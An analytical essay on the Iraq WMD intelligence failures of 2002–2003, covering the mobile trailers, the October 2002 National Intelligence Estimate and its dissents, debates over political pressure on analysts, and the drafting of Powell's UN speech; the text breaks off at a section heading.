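In April 2003 Kurdish forces stopped a strange trailer near Mosul, and in May American troops found a second in the city. On 7 May Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official, announced that American and British experts could see no function for the first trailer beyond making biological weapons (Rhem, *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility*, 2003). Three weeks later a joint CIA and DIA paper, *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), called the trailers the strongest evidence so far that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons programme.

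The agencies' argument began with Curveball, whom the CIA had still not met. He had picked out the trailer from a set of photographs that otherwise showed unrelated equipment, and had named some of its parts. This was a weak test, because he probably only had to spot the one vehicle that looked like a mobile plant. The agencies explained differences between the trailers and his description as improvements. For example, he had described 18 pumps, but the first trailer had three.

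The agencies also printed photographs of the trailers beside the drawings of mobile plants that Powell had shown to the UN. Those drawings may have been based less on Curveball's account than the comparison implied. In *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2006) reports that artists working for a CIA contractor apparently drew them from a list of equipment that CIA staff and the contractor thought such a plant would need. The Los Angeles Times reported instead that the artists worked from Curveball's sketches. If Leitenberg is right, the agencies were partly comparing the trailers with their own idea of a weapons plant.

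Managers at the site where the second trailer turned up said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units use to measure the wind before aiming. Caustic soda gives off hydrogen when it reacts with aluminium, which would explain both the caustic residue in the main vessel and the equipment for collecting gas. The CIA and the DIA admitted that these features were consistent with making hydrogen as well as biological weapons, but called the managers' account a plausible cover story.

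The agencies held the hydrogen and germ explanations to different standards. They objected that the trailers would make hydrogen inefficiently. But when reporters raised the same objection to the germ explanation, an official answered that Iraq "had a motivation to inefficiently produce a biological agent", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi trailers called strongest evidence of biological weapons*. The first trailer could not have made a finished weapon by itself, because it had no equipment to prepare the nutrients that bacteria grow in or to concentrate the product. The agencies supposed that one or two companion trailers, which nobody had found, did that work.

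The agencies treated the chemical tests in the same way. Preliminary samples contained no trace of five standard biological agents or their growth media, which the agencies had expected because they suspected Iraq had cleaned the trailer. But the samples also contained sodium azide and urea, and the agencies counted these against the hydrogen explanation.

The CIA had a better argument, which was that Iraq had never declared the trailers to UN inspectors. According to a DefenceTalk report, the CIA reasoned that Iraq would have risked nothing by declaring them if they were harmless. But Iraq also failed to declare harmless equipment. At an agricultural research centre near Baghdad, the Iraq Survey Group found several fermenters that Iraq should have declared, and no sign that anyone had meant them for weapons.

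On 27 May, the day before the CIA and the DIA published their paper, a team of nine experts sent by the Pentagon reported unanimously that the trailers were not for biological weapons, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *A war on weather balloons*. On 29 May Bush said of the trailers, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction", according to CBS News' *WMD Debate Is Back* (2006). The White House's *The Washington Post's Reckless Reporting On WMD Claims* (2006) defended Bush by pointing out that the public paper was the agencies' joint view and the team's report only preliminary. It quoted an intelligence official as saying that agencies do not change an agreed report because of a single field report. That is a reasonable rule for a settled judgment, but the agencies could have delayed publication for a few days, or told readers that experts who had examined the trailers disagreed.

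By August, most of the DIA's own engineering experts thought the trailers' most likely purpose was to make hydrogen, according to OODA Loop (2003). The Iraq Survey Group later judged that the trailers were impractical for making biological agents and that Iraq had almost certainly built them only to make hydrogen.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor studying a chemical works, a vaccine plant or an AI data centre could ask the questions that analysts missed or answered badly in these three cases.

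- Who else uses this equipment, and in what quantity? The assessor should get the specifications and price of the ordinary product before deciding that a purchase is unusual.
- Would the state have bought or built this even if it had no forbidden programme? If so, the discovery should hardly change the estimate.
- Have specialists in each possible use examined it? The CIA overruled the government's centrifuge experts, then relied on rocket experts who had not looked up the rocket.
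- What else would the forbidden programme need, and has anyone found it? An assessor who has to imagine the missing parts should become less confident.
- Does each explanation have to meet the same standard? If inefficiency counts against the innocent use, it should count equally against the forbidden one.
- Has the activity increased, or only the amount of watching? Analysts need to know when and how often the satellites looked.
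- How long would it take to convert the equipment, and would anyone outside notice? The answer tells political leaders how much time they would have if the state's intentions changed.

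## Writing the estimate: how suspicion became "high confidence"

By September 2002 the agencies had an informant they had never questioned, a disputed order for aluminium tubes and photographs of tanker trucks. In about three weeks they combined this material with Iraq's record in one agreed document, which omitted much of the doubt about the evidence.

### Three weeks in September

Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on 9 September, and three other members of the Senate's intelligence committee did the same within eight days. A National Intelligence Estimate usually takes three to six months, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, although the rules allowed a "fast track" of two to three weeks.

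Normally the National Intelligence Council sets out the questions, and one of its officers oversees the drafting. The agencies comment on the draft and argue over it at one or more meetings. An agency that cannot persuade the others may write a dissent, which the council prints in the estimate. Outside experts then review the text, and the heads of the agencies approve it at a meeting chaired by the DCI.

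In 2002 four of the council's officers divided up the subject and began by taking passages from earlier papers. They sent out a draft on 23 September, held a single all-day meeting on the 25th and circulated a second draft on the 26th. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October. No outside experts saw it. The IAEA had agreed with the Department of Energy that the tubes were not directly suited to centrifuges, yet the council's vice chairman said outside experts could only have supplied "an amen chorus", because nobody held different views.

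The agencies' nuclear panel, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, did not meet to discuss the tubes in the weeks before the drafting session, despite several attempts to convene it. According to the *Case Study*, the rush may have been avoidable. On 22 July the Senate committee's chairman had written to request an estimate covering Iraq's weapons among other things, but the CIA's congressional office never passed the letter to the officers responsible for the subject.

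The Senate committee and the Robb-Silberman commission both concluded that more time would not have changed the main judgments, and most of the analysts agreed. The haste did affect the wording. A CIA biological weapons analyst said that "we assess" should have come before the statement that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. An INR analyst shared the Air Force's doubt that Iraq's drones were for biological attack but did not join its dissent, and thought the speed of the process was probably to blame. Readers therefore saw only the Air Force's dissent on the drones.

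### From "could have" to "has"

The judgment on biological weapons changed more than any other. The table follows it through five papers, using wordings from the Senate committee's report.

| Paper | Judgment |
|---|---|
| February 1999, several agencies | Iraq has stocks of biological agent that it could put into weapons, or already has. Production is largely dormant. |
| December 2000, assessment for the White House | The agencies "cannot confirm" that Iraq has produced agents, though one credible source suggests it has. Iraq "retains stockpiles" of agents and munitions. |
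| January 2002, DIA | "Some aspects" of the programme are active, and most elements are "probably" larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. |
| October 2002, NIE | Baghdad "has" biological weapons. "We judge" that "all key aspects" are active and most elements are larger and more advanced. |
| October 2002, public white paper | The same judgments, without "we judge". |

The December 2000 assessment already included the flat statement about stockpiles, so the Senate committee was not quite right when it wrote that every earlier paper had stated only that Iraq "could have" biological weapons. But the assessment also acknowledged that production could not be confirmed, and the agencies dropped most such admissions from the NIE.

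The main new evidence was Curveball's reporting, which ended in September 2001. Analysts also pointed to building work at factories with civilian uses and to the old gaps in Iraq's accounts. In January 2002, the DIA still wrote "some aspects" and "probably". The wording became firmer after that, even though warnings in April and May about Curveball and one of his supposed supporters weakened the evidence for mobile plants.

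The judgment on smallpox lost its qualifications in a similar way. In December 2001 the agencies wrote that the chances were even that smallpox was part of Iraq's programme, but added that credible evidence was limited and rated the quality of their information "poor". Ten months later they repeated that estimate in the key judgments without either warning.

The key judgments came with a list of confidence levels, which the Parliament of Australia has reproduced. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that it was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, although they were divided over the nuclear one. They were also highly confident that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs". Since nobody had seen those portions, this confidence must have come mainly from Iraq's past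 behaviour. The Senate committee objected that the agencies had presented the gaps in their knowledge as a sign of larger programmes, without explaining that the programmes might be dormant.

In the list of confidence levels, the agencies also turned an estimate of the earliest date for an Iraqi nuclear weapon into a forecast. They wrote in the key judgments that without foreign material Iraq probably could not make a weapon until 2007 to 2009. In the list, they wrote that Iraq was "likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009".

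### How readers lost sight of the doubt

The tanker trucks were one case of what the commissioners and the Senate committee called "layering", or basing one uncertain judgment on another. The nuclear forecast can be broken down the same way. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the tubes were for centrifuges. If they were, suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that Iraq was rebuilding its whole programme, and if it was, an 80 per cent chance that it would have a bomb by the end of the decade. As with the trucks, the chance that all three were true is about 51 per cent.

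A reader who saw only the last step would think a bomb was 80 per cent likely. The correct figure could be above 51 per cent, because Iraq might get a bomb another way, such as by buying fissile material abroad. If that had a 10 per cent chance of happening if any of those steps failed, the total would be about 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how three analysts, each fairly confident about one step, can produce a forecast only slightly above 50 per cent.

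Some ordinary words also misled readers. The NIE called Curveball a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". According to the commissioners, the agencies apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but most readers would take "credible" to mean that he was reliable. The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" suggested broad support for a claim that rested almost entirely on him.

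The title of the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), added to the problem. CIA and DIA analysts told the Senate committee that every purchase of biological equipment cited in the estimate could have been for legitimate use, but the estimate did not raise the possibility that most or all of this activity was civilian. A senior INR analyst thought lay readers would assume the equipment was for weapons simply because it appeared in a document about weapons.

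The agencies often put their warnings where few people would see them. On page 13 of the estimate, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, they admitted that they knew even less about the programme than before the Gulf War. Analysts told the commissioners that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face these weapons, but they had not told the estimate's readers. The CIA had been more open in a June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda, where it called its approach "purposefully aggressive".

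Senior officials had also been reading about Iraq for months in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the CIA delivered each morning. The commissioners, who saw a selection, found that the articles often left out uncertainties and that some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer could become another article for the other readers. One official's questions about one informant's claims could therefore produce many articles that looked like accumulating evidence. By October, officials who had read them may have taken the NIE's judgments as firmer than intended.

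### The dissents

INR disagreed with the other agencies about the nuclear programme but did not rule one out. Its analysts believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire related capabilities. They did not think the evidence made "a compelling case" for a coherent programme, and they refused to forecast when Iraq might have a weapon. They thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets because Iraq wanted so many, had tested them in a way that suited rockets and had made little effort to keep the purchase secret.

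The NIE printed this view at the end of the key judgments, where a careful reader could find it. INR's doubts about African uranium were much harder to find. The NIE said on page 24 that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to buy uranium, but put INR's comment that the African reports were "highly dubious" in an annex on page 84.

The Department of Energy took the stranger position of rejecting the tubes as evidence while accepting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's other purchases, the uranium reports, and evidence about Iraq's nuclear staff and activity at suspect sites. A year earlier, it had looked at some of the same purchases and could not tell whether Iraq had started rebuilding. The CIA and the DIA, by contrast, said they would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes. The four agencies that analysed all types of intelligence on this question took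 the following positions.

| Agency | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is the other evidence enough without them? | Is Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | No |
| Yes to no | 2 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 |

Neither argument for a revived programme convinced a majority of these agencies, but they backed the conclusion three to one. The phrase "most agencies" hid the disagreement. It also gave the Department of Energy's centrifuge experts no more weight than the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and had sided with the CIA on the tubes.

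Dissents appeared only when an agency insisted on them. Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center later complained that the NIE left out their view that Iraq still had only 10 to 100 tons of chemical agent. The commissioners found that nobody had suppressed that view. The center had several chances to dissent through the DIA, and the DIA accepted the NIE's higher range because it thought the wording was cautious enough.

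### The American white paper

The CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), known as the white paper, on 4 October. A CIA analyst had begun drafting it in May at the request of a White House committee, and the National Security Archive points to a draft from July, two months before senators asked for the NIE. In September the National Intelligence Council's staff added a declassified version of the NIE's key judgments to the paper, which many people mistook for a summary of the NIE.

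| Subject | Classified key judgments | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed it. | Iraq has resumed it. |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500, but "little specific information". | Probably "a few hundred metric tons". |
| Biological attack | Iraq could deliver agents by bomb, missile, sprayer or covert operative. | Adds "potentially against the U.S. Homeland". |
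| Tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme. | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons. |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence thinks their main role is reconnaissance. | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents. No dissent given. |
| When Saddam would use these weapons | Low confidence. For now he seems to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. | Not covered. |

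The officer in charge of the white paper told the Senate committee that he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know which part of the government would publish the paper. But avoiding "we" did not require dropping the qualifiers. A 1998 white paper used "we" only once and still included phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably".

The council's officers also said that naming the Department of Energy would have helped Iraq choose a believable cover story. But they had already published the idea that the tubes were for conventional weapons. Leaving out the department's name mainly kept the public from learning that the government's own nuclear experts held that view.

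Three days later, Bush removed more of the doubt in a speech. UN inspectors had calculated that some missing growth medium "could have produced" about three times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) points out that Bush said Iraq had "likely produced" two to four times the declared amount, and in the next sentence called this a massive stockpile.

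### The British dossier and the 45 minutes

The British government had published its own dossier on 24 September. In the foreword Tony Blair, the prime minister, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. In March that year the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees British assessments, had described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". The Iraq Inquiry later concluded that the committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

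The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. British intelligence officials understood this to mean battlefield munitions, which troops could bring up from nearby stores. The dossier did not explain that, and some newspapers reported that British bases in Cyprus were 45 minutes from attack. The Butler review concluded that the committee should not have included the claim without stating what it was thought to refer to. It also reported that the claim's source had since come into doubt.

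### Stating confidence after Iraq

The first reforms dealt with sources. Analysts often could not tell whether several CIA reports came from one informant or more, so in September 2004 the agency began to describe its sources more fully. The National Intelligence Council began requiring each agency to check the reliability of its own sources before an estimate used them. It also brought the CIA and DIA officers who handle informants into the drafting from the start.

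In 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, required analysts to explain the uncertainty in their judgments. The 2015 version defines common terms numerically, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse how likely something is with how good the evidence is. The 2002 list of confidence levels would have broken this rule.

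There is little public evidence that these changes made estimates more accurate. In 2005 the commissioners thought it was too early to judge the first reforms. Scoring recent estimates against events, as scholars have done for those of 1957 to 1966, would be a good test, but most are still secret. The rules would have made the 2002 estimate easier to question, because a senator who read "95 per cent" could have asked what evidence supported the figure. But the rules would not have corrected analysts who sincerely believed the figure.

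## Whether political pressure shaped the intelligence

Analysts wrote the October 2002 estimate for a government that already wanted Saddam gone, and many people concluded that officials had pushed them towards the answer they gave. The usual name for this is politicization, the bending of intelligence judgments, or of their public use, towards what policymakers want. Writers on Iraq have applied the word to four different things:

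- Orders: a policymaker or manager tells analysts to change a judgment.
- Climate: nobody gives an order, but analysts know which answer their superiors would welcome.
- Selection: policymakers pick out the reports that suit them, or keep asking questions that will produce such reports.
- Overstatement: policymakers tell the public more than the agencies believe.

There is strong evidence that the intelligence was used selectively and overstated, and fairly good evidence that the political climate made analysts surer than they should have been. There is almost no evidence that anyone ordered them to change a judgment about Iraq's weapons.

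### Orders to change a judgment

Two American inquiries looked for political orders to shape the intelligence and found none. The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had not come under political pressure. The Robb-Silberman commissioners questioned the analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons, and all of them said that politics had never made them change a judgment. Their *Case Study* also quotes a former head of INR, the agency that dissented on the nuclear programme, who said policymakers "never once applied any pressure" to get the answer they wanted. The officers in charge of the NIE said they had heard from policymakers only about the deadline.

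Nearly all of this evidence is testimony from the people whose independence was in question. Jervis interviewed intelligence officials at several levels and met nobody who blamed political pressure for their own errors, but he points out that giving in may be harder to admit than an honest mistake. He also quotes Richard Kerr, who led one of the CIA's internal reviews. When a Senate investigator told Kerr that the committee had heard of analysts who felt pushed but could not find any, Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

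The commission's inquiry had other limits. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, so it interviewed them only about how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. The commission also relied on an inquiry by the CIA's ombudsman for politicization, who found no sign that pressure had changed any judgment. But the ombudsman was investigating why the CIA had been slow to reassess its position after the war.

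There is evidence of political pressure on another subject, Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, told the Senate that officials had pressed analysts to support links between Iraq and the terrorists behind the attacks of 11 September. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Politicization of the Intelligence Community is Extremely Dangerous* (2017), a former analyst in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center recalled that analysts there saw no substantial ties but were asked to look for evidence of them. The agencies reported contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda but never accepted that the two were working together. If officials had pressed the weapons analysts as hard, someone would probably have complained about that too. Officials had less need to press them, because most already believed Iraq had the weapons.

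### A climate with one welcome answer

The commissioners found no politicization, but they described much of what other people mean by the word. The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia told them of a "zeitgeist" in which policymakers' interest in Iraq's weapons pervaded the analysts' work and analysts increasingly thought war was inevitable. He added that this had not dictated their conclusions, and that he did not see how they could have reached different ones. The commissioners did not name him, but Paul Pillar, who later became a leading critic of the administration's use of intelligence, held that post from 2000 to 2005.

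The Department of Energy rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analysts said nobody had pressed them, directly or indirectly. But one said that the department "did not want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". According to Slate, the commission also noted that a former analyst had said the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively".

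The CIA's definition of politicization includes slanting a judgment, even unintentionally, to suit policymakers' unstated wishes. The Energy Department's position seems to fit that definition. Without the department's support, the four agencies that analysed all types of intelligence would have split two to two on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Pillar explained in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) how leaders' preferences can shape intelligence without direct pressure on analysts. Analysts learn what their leaders want by following the news and seeing which papers earn praise. Most intelligence judgments are matters of degree, based on ambiguous evidence, and many people help to write them, so a slight preference can shift a judgment a little at many points. Managers also question unwelcome drafts more closely than welcome ones.

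Uneven scrutiny of this kind can distort what leaders read even if every paper is honest. An office might draft 100 alarming papers and 100 reassuring ones. If its managers hold back 10 of the alarming papers and 50 of the reassuring ones, 64 per cent of the papers that reach leaders (90 of 140) will be alarming. The analysts could still truthfully tell an inquiry that nobody had changed what they wrote.

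Something like this probably happened at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre, where analysts told the commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. The commission said this was not unique to Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of WINPAC's analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical branch. The survey suggests that the CIA had a general problem with dissent, which may still have harmed its work on Iraq.

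Secrecy gave analysts another reason to defer. Jervis quotes a senior military intelligence officer who recalled that when Cheney said he was sure, people below him assumed he had seen reports they had not.

### Choosing the reports and the questions

Most of the well-documented cases of selection concern al-Qaeda. In 2002 the Pentagon's policy office tried to shape the CIA's analysis of terrorism. When that failed, according to Rockefeller, it presented senior policymakers with its own analysis, which attacked the CIA for not accepting a link between Iraq and 11 September. In February 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the office had acted inappropriately by circulating it.

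Jervis thinks it is acceptable for leaders to read raw reports and draw their own conclusions, as long as they don't imply in public that the agencies agree. That is a fair defence of reading the reports, but the policy office also gave officials a rival assessment that the agencies had already examined and rejected.

Policymakers can also influence which intelligence is gathered through the questions they ask. The Bush administration repeatedly asked for evidence of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Pillar argues that even when analysts answer such requests scrupulously, the resulting collection is biased because they have less time to look for anything else. The official who asked may then take the amount of material as evidence that the links exist.

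Probing questions are often hard to tell from pressure. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis suspects that how people judge them usually depends on their side of the policy debate. One practical test is whether officials question welcome reports as hard as unwelcome ones. The commissioners did not apply this test, but they considered it legitimate for policymakers to question a conclusion simply because they disliked it.

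Officials also controlled which intelligence reports the public saw. They could declassify a report that helped their case, while anyone who leaked one that weakened it risked prosecution.

### What officials said in public

In June 2008 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*. The report concentrated on five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell, and also covered statements by other officials. The first two findings below come from *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, a Los Angeles Times preview of the report, and the others come from Rockefeller's speech to the Senate.

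| Official claim | Finding |
|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons. | Largely in line with the agencies' assessments. |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme. | Some agencies agreed, but officials did not convey the disagreement. |
| Iraq is making chemical weapons (statements before the NIE). | Officials left out the agencies' uncertainty about whether it was. |
| Iraq has weapons facilities too deep for conventional bombing. | Not substantiated. |
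| Iraq and al-Qaeda are partners. | Not substantiated. |
| Saddam is prepared to give such weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States. | Contradicted by the available intelligence. |
| Mohamed Atta, one of the 11 September hijackers, met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. | Not confirmed by the agencies. |

The committee adopted the report by ten votes to five, and its Republican minority attacked the conclusions. The committee did not say why officials had made claims that the intelligence did not support. According to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the administration's main defence was that the intelligence had been wrong. That defence works for the first claim in the table but not for the claims about al-Qaeda, where the agencies were right and officials went beyond them or contradicted them.

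Jervis calls this kind of distortion a substitute for politicizing the agencies, since officials needed it only where analysts had not given them the message they wanted. The table mostly supports him. Officials usually only had to leave out the doubts about chemical and biological weapons, but they had to make claims about terrorism that the agencies rejected.

### The Downing Street memo

On 23 July 2002 Tony Blair met his senior ministers, military commanders and intelligence chiefs to discuss Iraq. A British newspaper published the secret minutes in May 2005, and they became known as the Downing Street memo. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, known as "C", had just returned from Washington. According to PBS's *Text of Downing Street Memo*, he reported that people there now saw military action as inevitable and that Bush wanted to justify it by the combination of terrorism and weapons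 of mass destruction, "but the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

Many critics of the war took this as written proof that officials had doctored the intelligence. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary (2005) argued that minutes of a meeting at this level were much stronger evidence than newspaper reports citing unnamed officials. Jervis thinks Dearlove was talking about al-Qaeda. He argues that British and American intelligence agreed almost completely about the weapons, so Dearlove would hardly have accused the Americans of inventing a conclusion his own service shared.

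Dearlove's later account supports Jervis. In a passage of Tenet's memoir reproduced by This Modern World, Dearlove said the minutes had misquoted him and that he had objected to the word "fixed". He had argued with Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Cheney's chief of staff, about Iraq and al-Qaeda, and he thought the people around Cheney were undisciplined in their use of the evidence. The website's author responded sarcastically, asking why the British government had never released the corrected minutes. Dearlove had good reason to soften the remark once it became public, but he also told the Iraq Inquiry about difficult conversations with Libby.

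Other parts of the minutes suggest that those at the meeting believed Iraq had the weapons but doubted that this justified a war. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called the case "thin" because Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and had less weapons capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. The chief of the defence staff asked what would happen if Saddam used such weapons on the first day of a war. Another official said Saddam could also use them against Kuwait, and the defence secretary added Israel.

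The minutes are therefore weak evidence that anyone altered the analysts' judgments about weapons. They do show that, ten weeks before the agencies finished the NIE, the head of MI6 thought Washington was set on war. Five days after the meeting, Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". *Tony Blair damned over Iraq war in Chilcot report* (Eaton, 2016) summarised the Iraq Inquiry's criticism that Blair had all but committed Britain to military action without agreeing it with his colleagues.

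The inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the September dossier. But his staff worked hard on its presentation. One of them, Daniel Pruce, suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee to interest the media. He wrote that the more the government advertised that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence, the better. Joshua Rovner quotes the message in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011).

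Blair was also hearing alarming assessments in private. In September 2002 the Foreign Office advised that "all of our intelligence reporting" showed Iraq reviving its programmes, according to documents released by the inquiry and quoted by War on the Rocks. Blair overstated the strength of the evidence, but his officials had told him the conclusion was right.

### Three explanations and what they predict

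Jervis argues that Saddam's record, the memory of 1991 and a few bad reports are enough to explain the errors without political pressure, though he allows that politics discouraged critical thinking and encouraged too much certainty. Pillar thinks policy determined how officials used the intelligence, and that knowing what officials wanted also influenced the analysts. Rovner gives pressure the largest role of the three. He argues that in the summer of 2002 American and British leaders had to win over sceptical publics, so they could no longer tolerate doubt or disagreement from their own agencies.

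These explanations lead to different expectations.

| Question | Jervis | Pillar | Rovner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would agencies free of the pressure believe? | Much the same. | Something similar, with more doubt. | Something similar, with more doubt. |
| When would judgments harden? | When new reports arrive. | As leaders' wishes become plain. | When leaders start selling the policy, in mid-2002. |
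| What would happen when inspectors found nothing? | Some rethinking, unless analysts blamed concealment. | Little interest in unwelcome questions. | No revision, because the agencies had published their views. |

Jervis reports that every intelligence service seems to have believed Iraq had active programmes, including those of countries that opposed the war. The governments opposed to the war had no reason to want that conclusion, so American and British analysts probably did not need pressure to reach it either. But the services had not all reached it independently. They shared reports, and Curveball's came from the German service, whose government opposed the war. The comparison also does not show how sure each service was, or whether any of them would have accepted the estimate of 500 tons of chemical agent. It is therefore much weaker evidence that the analysts' high confidence arose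 without pressure.

The rise in confidence during 2002 is harder to explain. Jessica Mathews, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked what besides political pressure could account for a year of changes that all made the threat look worse. Six months earlier, Carnegie had written more cautiously that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, in a passage reprinted in its *Intelligence Failures* (2004).

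Jervis answers that new reports came before the pressure. He is right about the tubes. By December 2001 the CIA was telling senior officials that it believed the tubes were meant for centrifuges, about half a year before Rovner thinks the pressure began. On chemical weapons, analysts had new satellite images of trucks, but Rovner points out that the upper figure of 500 tons came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war. Jervis's answer is weakest on biological weapons, because Curveball had stopped talking in 2001 and the main news about him in 2002 was bad.

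Another secret source may have raised senior officials' confidence. While the agencies were drafting the NIE, these officials received reports, apparently from Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, that were too sensitive to show to ordinary analysts. Jervis says the officers in charge of the estimate took the reports as powerful confirmation, and Tenet later said they had influenced his thinking. Rovner gives a nearly opposite account, in which Sabri reported that Iraq had no mobile biological plants and was at least 18 to 24 months from a crude nuclear warhead, even with imported material. Rovner adds that CIA headquarters refused to meet an officer who wanted to pursue this, and that someone told the officer, "It's about regime change." Until the original reports are public, Sabri's information cannot settle whether political pressure shaped the intelligence.

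Jervis's best argument that political pressure didn't shape the weapons intelligence is that the agencies resisted pressure on al-Qaeda. If they had been bending to the White House, he says, they would have given way there too. He cites Jami Miscik, the CIA's head of analysis, who reportedly threatened to resign over the pressure about al-Qaeda. In *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Daniel Nexon calls this use of her case a blunder, because officials choose the fights they think they can win. Pillar adds that the quarrels over terrorism left intelligence officers less willing to have another over weapons, where nearly everyone already agreed with the administration.

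Nexon and Pillar have the stronger argument here. The agencies' resistance on al-Qaeda shows that pressure could not overturn a judgment that analysts held firmly. But analysts were less sure of the details about weapons and already leaned toward the administration's view, so slight pressure might have been enough to sway them. Pillar's account also predicts the resistance on al-Qaeda, so that resistance is weak evidence for choosing between him and Jervis.

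The agencies' failure to reconsider in early 2003 is the strongest evidence that politics affected their own work, and Jervis largely accepts it. UN inspectors found nothing at a supposed biological weapons plant and saw the aluminium tubes being used in rockets, yet neither American nor British intelligence reassessed its position. One possible innocent reason is that the inspectors had followed up only about half of the leads Britain gave them. But Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking closely at the evidence once they saw that both governments were committed to war and would not accept a reassessment.

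Rovner's explanation is that the agencies had published their conclusions and would have had to admit publicly that they were wrong. Events after the invasion support him. The CIA's managers were slow to disown Curveball, partly because they worried about how it would look to the agency's leaders and to "downtown", meaning the White House and other policymakers. A chemical weapons analyst who pressed for a reassessment in late 2003 said he was told to leave WINPAC. In March 2005, two years after the invasion and ten months after the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports, WINPAC had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological programme.

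## Presenting the case: Colin Powell at the United Nations

On 5 February 2003 Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, using satellite images, recorded conversations and a model vial of anthrax. He promised that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources". He and his staff had spent days checking the speech's claims, and had removed or softened more than two dozen doubtful ones. But in 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that much of what the CIA had supplied or approved for the speech was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

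### The drafts

In early December 2002 the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, asked the CIA to reply to Iraq's new weapons declaration. A WINPAC analyst wrote the first draft. On 28 December the NSC judged it less detailed than the NIE and asked McLaughlin for more detail. The national intelligence officer for nuclear programmes then rewrote it as a speech, without knowing who would deliver it.

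On 24 January the NSC still thought the nuclear case was weak. The officer faxed more material the same day, including an argument that Saddam had set "red lines" for using forbidden weapons and was unlikely to have done so if he had none. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the red lines were part of a plan for conventional defence.

Meanwhile Cheney's office was preparing its own version. *The Path to War* (Burrough, Peretz and colleagues, 2004), a Vanity Fair article, reports that Libby led the team that assembled a 48-page dossier. Powell gave it to his chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, on 29 January and told him to start work at the CIA. The White House then sent 45 more pages on terrorism and human rights. By the end of the first day Wilkerson's group had thrown all of it out, partly because they suspected that much of it came from the Iraqi National Congress.

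In a memoir, Powell (2012) gives another reason, that Libby had written a lawyer's brief whose assertions nobody could trace to the NIE or to other intelligence. Powell adds that Tenet denied any part in it and said he had only given the NSC the NIE and raw material. This account understates the CIA's role, because McLaughlin had sent the NSC a revised version of the draft speech near the end of January. The Senate committee reports that Powell's team worked on a draft that NSC speechwriters had modified, so it may not have started from nothing. Outsiders cannot check how much of each draft survived. The CIA refused to give the committee its early versions, and the committee never asked for the dossier from Cheney's office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*.

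### The days at Langley

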